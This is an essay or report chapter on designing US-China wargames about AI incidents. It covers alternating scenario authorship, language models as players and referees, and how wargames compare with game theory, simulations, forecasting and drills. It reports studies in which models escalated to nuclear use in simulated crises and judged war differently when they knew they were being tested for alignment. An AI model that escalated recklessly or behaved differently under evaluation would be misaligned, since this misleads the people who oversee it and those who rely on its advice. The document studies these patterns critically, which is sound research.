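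Both institutions were therefore willing to use the same result, and neither changed its position. Ownership is better measured by whether an institution does something it would not otherwise have done than by how often officials quote a report, a measure that would have counted both institutions as successes. The exercises may also have built trust among the specialists who ran them, but eight years of such work did not lead the governments to agree on a joint defence.

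The American and Chinese armies have taken turns hosting rather than leading. They held a Disaster Management Exchange every year from 2005 to 2020, and it normally rotated between the two countries, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. and China Hold Joint Disaster Management Exercise* (2020). The Americans hosted in 2017, when the subject was a flood in a third country (Barbour, 2017, *U.S., China Armies Open 13th Annual Disaster Management Exchange*). The Chinese military hosted the next round in Nanjing (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2018). A year later, about 35 people from each side met in Hawaii and spent three days on a scenario about a volcanic eruption in an invented country (Schuster, 2019, *US-China hold 15th Annual Disaster Management Exchange*).

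A host doesn't necessarily write the scenario, so this is only indirect evidence about authorship. It does suggest that a regular rotation can keep people meeting when relations are poor. From 2017 to the end of 2020, the exchange was the only bilateral exercise the two militaries still held, according to the Congressional Research Service. But their overall contacts still fell, from 41 in 2014 to no more than 20 a year during the first Trump administration. The subject also made cooperation easy, since neither government could blame the other for a volcanic eruption. Each could blame the other for an AI incident, and a rival's framing of the scenario matters most when blame is possible.

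### Workshops between people in conflict

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent decades bringing together politically influential people from opposing sides, especially Israelis and Palestinians. His *problem-solving workshops* were private and non-binding. Participants explained what their side needed and feared, then looked for solutions that might satisfy both. Kelman hoped they would share the ideas with people in power at home.

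Participants have rated such workshops highly, but their ratings can't show whether the workshops affected a conflict. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) warned that measuring long-term effects directly might not be feasible. Too many other events between a workshop and a treaty could influence the outcome. The workshops also had no scenario and no author in the sense used here. They support the claim that private meetings can help enemies understand each other, but a shared exercise might have that benefit regardless of who wrote it.

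Better evidence on attitudes comes from Sri Lanka. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied people who had attended a four-day peace workshop during the country's ethnic conflict. They showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group than two control groups did. Such feelings towards other people are closest to trust in the other delegation, but a negotiator can understand an opponent's fears and still expect him to cheat.

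To show that taking turns as author builds trust and ownership, an exercise has to produce more of both than an ordinary meeting between the same people. If participants become friendlier just because they spent three days together, the organisers will be tempted to credit the turn-taking.

### A two-session exercise on an AI incident

Two sessions would be enough to try out the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Lonergan points out that the agreement to create it has no means of enforcement or verification. An official who receives a warning through the channel will have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

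The two delegations could first agree on a one-page premise in which an AI agent has entered the control systems of a large port, cargo has stopped moving, and nobody knows whether anyone sent the agent. In both sessions, players would have to decide whether to use the channel, how much to tell the other government, whether to let its engineers see the records, and whether to shut down related systems. An American team would expand the premise into a full scenario for session one, and a Chinese team would do the same for session two. Each team would decide whose company made the agent, which port it entered, what players don't know, and what the three injects will be.

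The Americans may well choose a scenario about a Chinese agent in Los Angeles, and the Chinese one about an American agent in Shanghai. Playing both would be useful because it could reveal inconsistencies that neither scenario would reveal alone. For example, everyone would notice if the American players demanded China's records in session one and refused to share their own in session two.

Both teams give their finished drafts to a facilitator from a third country before the first session. Three safeguards then apply to each draft:

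| Safeguard | How it works | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | An American, a Chinese and a third-country engineer have a week to mark claims about AI and past events as supported, disputed or invented for the game. The author corrects errors and labels disputed claims. | Change the plot or soften a decision |
| Limited veto | The other side may strike one detail that insults a living leader, discloses sensitive information or could get a player into legal trouble at home. The author replaces it, and the final report records the change. | Remove the incident or the question of who caused it |
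| Swapped roles | Delegations play their own governments in the morning. In the afternoon they exchange roles and replay the most difficult turn. | Show how the real government would act |

Each side gets only one veto so that it has to decide what it objects to most. The teams swap governments for the afternoon replay, so that each has just watched the other play its own. After the replay, each delegation has half an hour to correct how the other portrayed it. The swap should also discourage authors from slanting the scenario, since an author who gives the other government an impossible position will have to play it in the afternoon.

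These safeguards matter because the exercise has a known last turn. Collecting the drafts early stops the Chinese team from retaliating for session one, but it also means the American team has no retaliation to fear. If the delegations want the prospect of future turns to restrain them, they need to leave open the possibility of a third and fourth session.

Before play starts, each delegation writes down one result that would lead it to change its advice. This is meant to avoid what happened with missile defence, where both sides found support for what they already wanted. Afterwards, one American and one Chinese note-taker produce a single record of the decisions, and each delegation adds its own interpretation. Readers can then distinguish what both sides agree happened from how each side interprets it.

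### An experiment

Two sessions could show that the format works and reveal some surprises, but they couldn't show that taking turns had caused any increase in trust. Researchers would need to compare turn-taking with other ways of dividing the writing to show that.

A cheap first experiment could test whether players' beliefs about who wrote a scenario affect how fair they find it. Researchers would give American and Chinese graduate students the same two scenarios. They would tell some groups that Americans wrote both, some that Chinese writers did, and some that each side wrote one, then explain the deception afterwards. Since the text would be the same for every group, any difference in perceived fairness must come from the supposed author. If there were no difference, the second step of the argument for taking turns would fail.

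The main experiment would have players write the scenarios. It would pair four-person teams, one from each country, and randomly assign whether one team in the pair wrote both scenarios, the teams took turns, or they wrote both together. Every pair would receive the same background facts, cover the same two subjects in random order and have the same total writing time. If only one team wrote, a coin toss would decide which country's team did so.

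The key measure is how each team judges a scenario its rival wrote. Researchers would compare the judgments of teams that also wrote a scenario with those of teams that wrote none. An average rating of the whole series would be misleading on its own, because people may simply like the half they wrote.

To measure trust in the other delegation, the researchers could give each player ten dollars and let them send any part of it to someone on the opposing team. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the recipient would decide how much to return. To measure personal ownership, they could see who volunteers to correct the final report unpaid, especially the part about the rival's scenario. They could also ask players whether the other government would honestly report an AI accident, although a weekend exercise with students is unlikely to change many of their answers. Measuring institutional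 use would require a later study with working officials and a check after six months on whether their agencies had changed anything.

The experiment would need about 64 pairs of teams for each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two arrangements, at the usual significance level. Testing three arrangements with teams of four would take 192 pairs, or 1,536 people, which is more than played the Tantalus games on cyber deterrence. Teams of two would cut the number to 768. The researchers should also question everyone again a year later, since goodwill right after the exercise may not last.

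If teams that had written a scenario judged their rival's no more fairly than teams that had never written one, taking turns would only have spread the suspicion evenly. Joint authorship might also build just as much trust. In that case, experts who didn't know who had written each scenario could compare how difficult the decisions were. If the jointly written scenarios were as demanding, there would be little reason to take turns, except that two governments may find it easier to agree on whose turn it is to write than on a shared text.

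## Language models as players, judges and scenario writers

An experiment with 1,536 human players would take months to organise. A language model, an AI system that responds to text with text, can finish a short exercise in under a minute. Organisers can give it almost any job, such as playing a president, adjudicating the moves or writing the scenario and its injects, while people or other models do the rest. For example, *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluated an AI system as the opposing state in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic.

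### One turn in Snow Globe

Snow Globe is a free program from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen explain in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) that earlier computer players mostly needed games with a fixed list of moves. In Snow Globe, players use ordinary sentences to say what they want to do, and a model writes what happens next.

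One of their examples is a dispute between two invented countries. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, has declared independence, and its leaders want to join neighbouring Crimsonia. A turn goes like this:

1. The program assembles a prompt for the president of Azuristan. It contains the history of the game so far, a short description of the president (here, someone who wants to avoid war at all costs) and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?"
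2. The model returns a plan. The president will open talks, offer Tyriana economic incentives to stay, send more troops to the border and, if war looms, consider a peaceful division of the country.
3. The program sends a similar prompt for the premier of Crimsonia, leaving out the president's plan. The premier's plan is to support Tyriana, propose mediation and avoid provocative troop movements.
4. Both plans go to the model again, this time as referee. The prompt tells it to weave them into a story about the next month and to "include unexpected consequences".
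5. The model returns the outcome, which the program adds to the history for the next turn. Talks begin, other countries threaten sanctions, and several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan.

The referee's story leaves out the economic incentives for Tyriana, then presents the defections as a surprise. The incentives may have persuaded the leaders, or the model may have just supplied the twist that the prompt called for. Players could ask a human facilitator which it was. They could ask a model too, but its answer would be new text that might have nothing to do with how it produced the ruling. Hogan and Brennen say that when refereeing goes wrong, the model usually repeats an earlier outcome or makes up plans that no player proposed.

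They also ran the dispute 20 times with each of three pairs of leaders, with each run lasting a single one-year turn. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs with a dove and a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. The hawks' descriptions included instructions to pursue their aims even if this required starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

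To simulate an AI incident, Hogan and Brennen used HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random incident and then random injects. One model played a technology company's entire management. In the sample game, the company's chess-playing robot broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The model produced a six-part plan that included an apology, an investigation, a recall if the investigation found faults, and more safety training. In the inject, employees were furious because most had learned of the accident online or from outsiders. The model responded with staff forums, press releases and more training.

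The inject happened to expose a gap in the first plan, which covered informing the family, the chess community and the public but not employees. A more serious gap went unnoticed, as neither answer specified whether the robot could keep playing against children during the investigation. Among a group of managers, the head of safety would probably have wanted to withdraw the robot at once, and somebody from sales might have objected. The single model listed sensible measures without having to choose between them.

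### Players with AI assistants

The CIA and In-Q-Tel have also used Snow Globe with human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each player chose a character for their AI assistant from a list that included Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician and Strategist.

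An earlier trial session used Mistral 7B, a small model whose knowledge ended in 2022. Some players tried to look up current events with it and became frustrated. In testing, the model often leaned towards diplomacy even when this didn't suit its assigned character. For the April game, the organisers switched to the larger GPT-4o and gave players sample prompts.

Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Presumably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. The finding about new suggestions is still the most useful, because a player can judge an idea on its merits wherever it came from. All respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this is weaker evidence, because some of the facts concerned invented countries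 and only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts, asked for sources. All six players had assistants, so the game can't show whether the assistants improved the group's strategy.

### Models against 214 experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with people. The latest version includes 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in an earlier version.

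The teams advise the American president in a fictional crisis in 2026. An aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, teams recommend when the fleet may fire and how it may use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and China either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo. The misfire happens whatever a team recommended, so the exercise is not strictly a wargame, but this design lets the researchers compare how teams respond to the same events.

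The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. For each simulated team, one model wrote the whole discussion among six players, whose backgrounds were based on those of real participants, and then chose from the same 21 actions as the experts.

The researchers found no significant difference in how often experts and GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the oldest model came closest to the experts. With only 48 human teams, though, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Both experts and models changed their choices according to China's behaviour. The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5.

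The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and more cautious in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. In the second move, all three increased domestic arms production more often than the experts did. After starting with calming measures, expert teams turned to aggressive ones in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

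The discussions differed more clearly. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, so the discussion length, which an organiser might choose for convenience, changed the advice. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. Snow Globe's hawks and doves did behave differently, perhaps because their descriptions gave them different goals, whereas the president gave the pacifists and sociopaths the same three priorities.

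### Where escalation comes from

In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel described games in which models played countries and a separate model summarised the consequences of each day's actions. All five models they used were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) had newer, leading models play the rival leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of his simulations.

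Researchers disagree about the cause. Payne thinks it lies in the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the game leads models to escalate. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had models play two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and the crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out of the crisis. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear strikes. They ran each version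 only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the two studies mattered.

The Snow Globe runs give their suspicion some support, because changing only the leaders' goals raised the number of armed conflicts from 1 in 20 runs to 14. But the game can't be the whole explanation, since models respond differently to the same situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should strike a defenceless opponent. Five of them recommended a strike in nearly every condition. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended one 93 per cent of the time when prompted in English, 17 per cent when prompted in Japanese, and 37 per cent when an English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. The advice therefore depended on the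 model, the situation and the language of reasoning.

The purpose of an exercise may also affect its results. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war change when researchers are testing whether the models behave as their developers intend. Rivera and colleagues told the models in their study that their actions would have real-world consequences. Differences like this could explain part of the disagreement between studies.

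League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. These runs would be inexpensive and would answer their question. Giving human teams the same instructions would also be worthwhile, because people told to win a dispute may also use weapons they otherwise wouldn't.

### What a thousand runs measure

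If an organiser ran Snow Globe's two hawks a thousand times and got armed conflict in 700 runs, the usual 95 per cent interval would be 67 to 73 per cent, compared with 46 to 88 per cent for the original 14 in 20 runs. The larger sample would give a precise estimate of how often one model produces a war with these prompts and settings, but it would not show how often two governments would fight.

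Let *p* be the rate at which the simulation produces war, *q* the real rate for governments in that situation and *n* the number of runs. The expected squared error in estimating *q* from those runs is (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and more runs reduce only the second term. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.4, the typical error is about 32 percentage points after 20 runs and still 30 after a thousand. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives consistent readings that are all too heavy.

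How much the games vary between runs depends partly on a setting. Snow Globe deliberately randomises the model's output, and an operator who turned the randomness down could get a thousand nearly identical games. Their similarity would not be evidence that real governments are predictable.

Using several models can reveal errors peculiar to one of them. But many models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers also share software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which studies whether models choose unlawful or harmful military targets, adapted the simulation built by Rivera and colleagues, so a flaw in the original design could affect both sets of results.

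*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a warning from 1979 that computer-played crises could mislead policymakers because computers can't capture the complexity of real decisions. Panda and Reddie now call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, since wargames exist to study how people think. League and Dawson reply that governments will increasingly decide with AI advisers, so the behaviour of those advisers is worth studying in its own right. They have a point, because if a ministry used the model in question, a thousand runs would be good evidence about the advice it was likely to get, provided the prompts resembled the ministry's own. But the runs wouldn't show whether the minister would follow that advice.

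### Good uses and a safety case

Many uses of models don't depend on such predictions. In Defense One (2025), wargamers argued that using AI to brainstorm or prepare materials on a familiar topic is fairly sound, because people can cross-check the results. The risk is higher when the topic is poorly understood, and highest when the game is also new. An automated game about AGI usually has both problems, but an organiser can still use it to find possibilities for people to check.

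Speed is the strongest argument for using language models in wargames. League and Dawson expect hundreds of runs in hours, where human games would take months to produce dozens. An organiser could change the attacker, the warning time or the strength of a model's safeguards and see which changes alter the plans. The organisers of an American and Chinese exercise could have models play both scenarios fifty times beforehand to find any inject that stops making sense after a particular decision.

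CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people use the method. A small AI company could rehearse its response to a model theft with staff in the main roles and language models playing the regulator, a journalist and the cloud provider. The small model Hogan and Brennen prefer runs on a gaming laptop, so the company wouldn't have to send confidential plans to an outside service. The staff would get practice even if the simulated regulator were unrealistic, as long as nobody mistook its answers for the real regulator's policy.

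Using such games to inform policy is more controversial. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames in *Shall We Play a Game?*. In a 2026 position paper, Matlin and Riedl demand an auditable safety case before automated games inform policy. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check.

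*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers an archive of 3,615 crisis games about Greenland, meant to compare models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in English, Danish and Chinese. A check of response times, costs and other traces showed that 1,160 of the games probably came from a stand-in program rather than a language model. Another 270 were uncertain, and none of the Danish or Chinese games was clearly real. The paper discloses this and bases its main conclusions on the English games. Without the check, readers could have mistaken placeholder output for evidence about how language affects a crisis.

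Published experiments show at least five kinds of failure that a safety case would have to address:

| What can go wrong | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions produce the result | Nuclear use followed when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its terms | The same game with and without the goal |
| The model repeats history | In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before | Games in which the earlier history is different |
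| Players don't play their roles | Teams of pacifists and sociopaths made similar choices in Lamparth and colleagues' simulations | The same game with the roles swapped |
| The model reacts to being tested | Models judged war differently when researchers were testing their alignment | Runs with and without any mention of a test |
| The records are not what they seem | A stand-in program apparently produced about a third of the Greenland games | Every prompt and reply, with the model version, time and cost |

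The best reply is that human exercises would fail this standard too. The findings from 43 games of Intelligence Rising rested largely on three facilitators' memories, and nobody can replay a meeting of officials with one sentence changed. League and Dawson say critics should compare AI players with human players rather than with perfection. If policymakers demanded a safety case only for automated games, they might rely instead on human games that are harder to check. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, found that simulations can be useful alongside existing tools if their designers fit them to the institution's work.

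This reply is convincing when the game is used to find ideas or possible gaps in a plan, but weaker when it is used to predict a government's choice, because officials in a human game at least resemble the people who would decide. Readers are also more likely to place too much trust in "war in 700 of 1,000 runs" than in a facilitator's "quite a few games", because the figure sounds more authoritative. And if automated games are easier to record and replay, their organisers have less excuse for not providing the evidence. It would be reasonable to ask for little evidence when a model only suggests injects, and for a full safety case when a ministry wants to quote a percentage.

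### An author trained on one country's texts

Snow Globe can also write a scenario from a short prompt, identify the main actors and draft the injects. If an organiser asks a model trained mostly on American texts for an AI crisis between the United States and China, the draft may well resemble the American version of the South Korean bank theft, which starts with a Chinese crime and places the decision in Washington. No one seems to have tested this directly. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites research that found measurable political leanings in models' answers, and a leaning could affect whether a company or a regulator causes the crisis in a scenario.

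A model can also learn conventions from human authors. The prewritten text of the Tyriana scenario describes Azuristan as a corrupt but Western-backed democracy and Crimsonia as an autocracy that violates human rights. Their names evoke blue and red, the colours that American wargamers traditionally give to their own side and the enemy. A model trained on hundreds of such scenarios may reproduce this pattern even if nobody asks it to include a villain.

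Writing the prompt in Chinese would not necessarily produce a Chinese official's view. League and Dawson cite a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that models give answers more favourable to a government when the prompt is in the language of a country with strong control of the press. Neither an English nor a Chinese prompt therefore gives good evidence of how Chinese leaders argue in private, because the answers may reflect American analysts' idea of those leaders if the prompt is in English and state media's portrayal of them if it is in Chinese.

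Models could also undermine alternating authorship without anyone intending it. If the American and Chinese delegations used the same model to draft their scenarios, the same assumptions would shape both texts, even though the delegations took turns writing them. Each delegation could partly avoid this if, before using a model, it wrote down its main fear, the opening event and the decision it wants players to face.

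Organisers could also give the same page of facts to an American and a Chinese model, ask each for a scenario in English and Chinese, and compare the four drafts. The delegations could discuss who does wrong first in each draft, whose decision the players face, and which options are listed first. An omission common to all four would be harder to spot, so a reader from a third country would still help.

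## How wargames compare with other ways of simulating policy

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Whether this hotline would reduce the risk of an accident escalating into retaliation depends partly on who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. The two governments haven't publicly specified either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

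Besides running a wargame, researchers could study the question by analysing the crisis mathematically, programming a simulation, asking forecasters or testing the phone. Each method needs different information, and most answer a slightly different question from the one the officials asked.

### Game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst lists the players, their options and a payoff for each player in every combination of choices. Without needing anyone to play the game, the analyst then looks for an *equilibrium*, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

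Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin has damaged networks in both countries. Each government must decide whether to hold back or retaliate, without knowing what the other will do. These invented payoffs give the American result first:

| | China holds back | China retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US retaliates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both retaliate. If Washington thinks Beijing will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to Washington and retaliating is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Washington should therefore hold back if *p* is above one half. A call that raised its estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 per cent would prevent retaliation.

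Now suppose that retaliating against a government that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it destroys the other side's ability to respond. Retaliation is then worth one point more than holding back whatever *p* is, so the hotline makes no difference.

Even with the original payoffs, a call may not work. A government that plans to retaliate still wants the other to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 1. It would give the same assurances as an honest government, so the listener has little reason to believe either. The hotline would work better if it carried something hard to fake, such as server records that the other side's engineers could check.

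*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses the same method to study the AI race. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

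Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), at a cost of *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, which makes the advantage 16. The result depends on whether the cost is higher or lower than that:

| A country's choice | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, against a baseline rival | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated, against a baseline rival | 66 | 36 |
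| Baseline, against an accelerating rival | 34 | 4 |
| Accelerated, against an accelerating rival | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When the cost is 40, each country does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make, which makes this a *coordination game*.

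Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, restraint is rational for a country only if the downsides outweigh the advantage and the country expects its rival to show restraint too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other is constrained.

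The model lets us calculate how confident a country must be that its rival will be restrained before restraint is the better choice. With the numbers above, the chance of the rival being restrained must exceed 16/*c*, which is 40 per cent when *c* is 40 and 80 per cent when *c* is 20. Two people who disagree about restraint can therefore find out whether they disagree about how great the danger is, how valuable the prize is or how likely the rival is to be restrained.

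The case for racing also assumes that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a rival that has already accelerated adds no danger. If a second racer added a further cost of more than 16, caution would be the better response even to an accelerating rival. If *c* were also high enough, caution would be rational for each country whatever it expected the other to do, which would support Martin and Kelly's conclusion much more strongly. Abraham and colleagues mention this assumption among those that future work could change.

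In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose racing has a net advantage of 6, as in the first column, and caution earns one extra point in each round without AGI. If both countries stick to their initial choices, mutual caution is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 14 per cent. This is a reason to negotiate early, while the chance is still low, although the model keeps it constant rather than raising it as technology improves.

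Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but someone has to choose the payoffs, and the model gives both countries the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the risks. It also assumes that governments control how fast companies work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly models a series of interactions between two main actors, the United States and China. Game theory typically misleads when readers mistake a consequence of the chosen payoffs for a discovery about the world.

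### Agent-based models and system dynamics

An *agent-based model* is a computer program in which many simulated people or organisations follow rules and react to one another. The modeller sets the rules and starting conditions, runs the program many times and looks for patterns that no single rule produces on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the approach as a bridge between theory and observation, useful where experiments on people would be unethical, costly or difficult.

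To study the hotline, the modeller would need a rule for how alarm spreads. For example, each ministry, military command, bank and AI company might cut its connections with the other country once a certain number of others had done so. A hotline message would raise that number for every organisation that received and believed it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of rule in 1978 to explain riots. In a version of his example with 100 offices, the first cuts its connections immediately, the second does so once one other office has, the third once two have, and so on until all 100 are disconnected. If a phone call persuades only the second office to wait until two others have acted, the process stops after the first, even though the average office is almost exactly as nervous as before. If the call instead persuades only the fiftieth office to wait for one more, the 49 before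 it still disconnect. A hotline could therefore prevent many more disconnections if it reached the most nervous offices than if it reached only the calmer ones.

Alessio Buscemi and colleagues used simulated agents in 2025 to study trust in AI regulation. Developers chose whether to behave safely, regulators whether to enforce rules, and users whether to trust AI systems. When language models made the choices, they tended to be less trusting and cooperative than agents that followed standard game-theoretic rules. That may reflect the language models more than real regulators. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) describes experiments in which agents cooperated less when instructed to be competitive and more when instructed to be altruistic. Agent-based models typically fail because the modelers invent the rules, and thousands of runs make the results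 look like observed data.

*System dynamics* models track quantities that build up or drain away, such as money, computing power or alarm, rather than individuals. The modeller draws the feedback loops between these quantities, estimates how strong and how slow each loop is, and calculates how the quantities change over time. In a crisis, for example, a loop could form if American precautions alarmed Chinese leaders, whose own precautions then alarmed American leaders.

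Suppose this loop makes alarm grow by 20 per cent an hour. After 12 hours, alarm is almost nine times its original level. If an immediate call made it fall by 5 per cent an hour instead, it would roughly halve in that time. If the governments needed six hours to arrange the call, alarm would still be more than double its original level after 12 hours. In this model, having staff on duty at night to avoid that delay could matter as much as what they say.

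GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, has a similar loop, although it is strictly an economic model. Investment in computing power improves AI, AI does more of the work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Such models help people reason about delays and runaway growth. They usually fail because they average over important differences. For example, a model that tracks only the national level of alarm could miss a war started by a single commander who panics while that level is still low.

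### Expert forecasting

In a *Delphi panel*, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. RAND developed the method during the Cold War. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), which summarises a commentary by the forecasting researcher George Wright, credits the improvement between rounds mainly to the reasons panellists read. An organiser who reports only the average answer therefore leaves out the reasons, which are the most useful part.

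A *forecasting tournament* adds scores. Participants give probabilities for events with clear deadlines, and the organisers reward those whose probabilities turn out to be most accurate. A question about the hotline might read:

> Will either government publicly confirm, by 31 December 2028, that it used the channel within 24 hours of learning of an AI incident?

Forecasters can answer this question, but their answer doesn't tell officials whether using the channel would reduce escalation. The organisers could also ask for the probability of sanctions or military action within 30 days of an incident if the governments use the channel, and the probability if they don't. Comparing the two still wouldn't show whether calls help, because governments may call mainly during the worst incidents. Forecasters could then correctly expect more escalation after calls even if every call reduced it.

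Evidence from past hotlines is mixed. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Forecasters would have to judge which case an AI incident would more closely resemble.

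Forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists gave it an 8.6 per cent chance of doing so by 2025, and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting typically fails when change is faster than anything in the forecasters' experience. But the tournament recorded the probabilities in advance, so anyone can see the mistake, whereas most after-action reports on wargames don't allow this kind of check.

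### Operational drills

A drill needs a written procedure, the staff who would carry it out and a standard for success. The organisers send a test alert, then record how long each step takes and what goes wrong. For example, developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to send a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could drill this by giving its night shift a fictional incident and timing how long it takes to send the report.

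A hotline drill would show whether the duty officer in Beijing receives an alert, understands it and knows whom to wake. American and Soviet operators tested their Cold War hotline every hour. Regular tests would also help Washington and Beijing form the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues want in place before the first AI crisis.

But a drill can give false reassurance because it tests only whether people are able to follow a procedure. In the balloon crisis, China's minister didn't want to talk, and successful test calls wouldn't have changed that.

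### What a wargame would add

In a wargame about the hotline, an American team might learn that an American lab's model has probably entered a Chinese power company's network. The team must decide for itself whether to call. The player representing the lab may object that calling would mean admitting liability. Another player may want to wait until engineers are certain, but by then the Chinese team could have found the model on its own.

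If the Americans do call, the Chinese players have to decide whether the warning is an honest admission or a cover story for an attack that has already begun. They might shut down part of the grid as a precaution, which the Americans could mistake for preparation for war. A misunderstanding over one sentence could therefore determine whether a hotline calms a crisis or makes it worse.

The other methods can represent all of this, but only if someone thinks to include it. The two-by-two game above has no option to delay the call, and the agent-based rule assumes that a message always calms whoever believes it. In a wargame, a player can do something the organisers didn't expect, and the other team then has to interpret it.

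A few games aren't enough to estimate how often governments would react in these ways. That would take dozens of groups, half of them playing with a hotline. Running thousands of games between language models instead would mainly measure the models' own tendencies. Wargames typically fail because their players or scenario differ from the real case in a way that changes the decision.

### Role-play against game theorists

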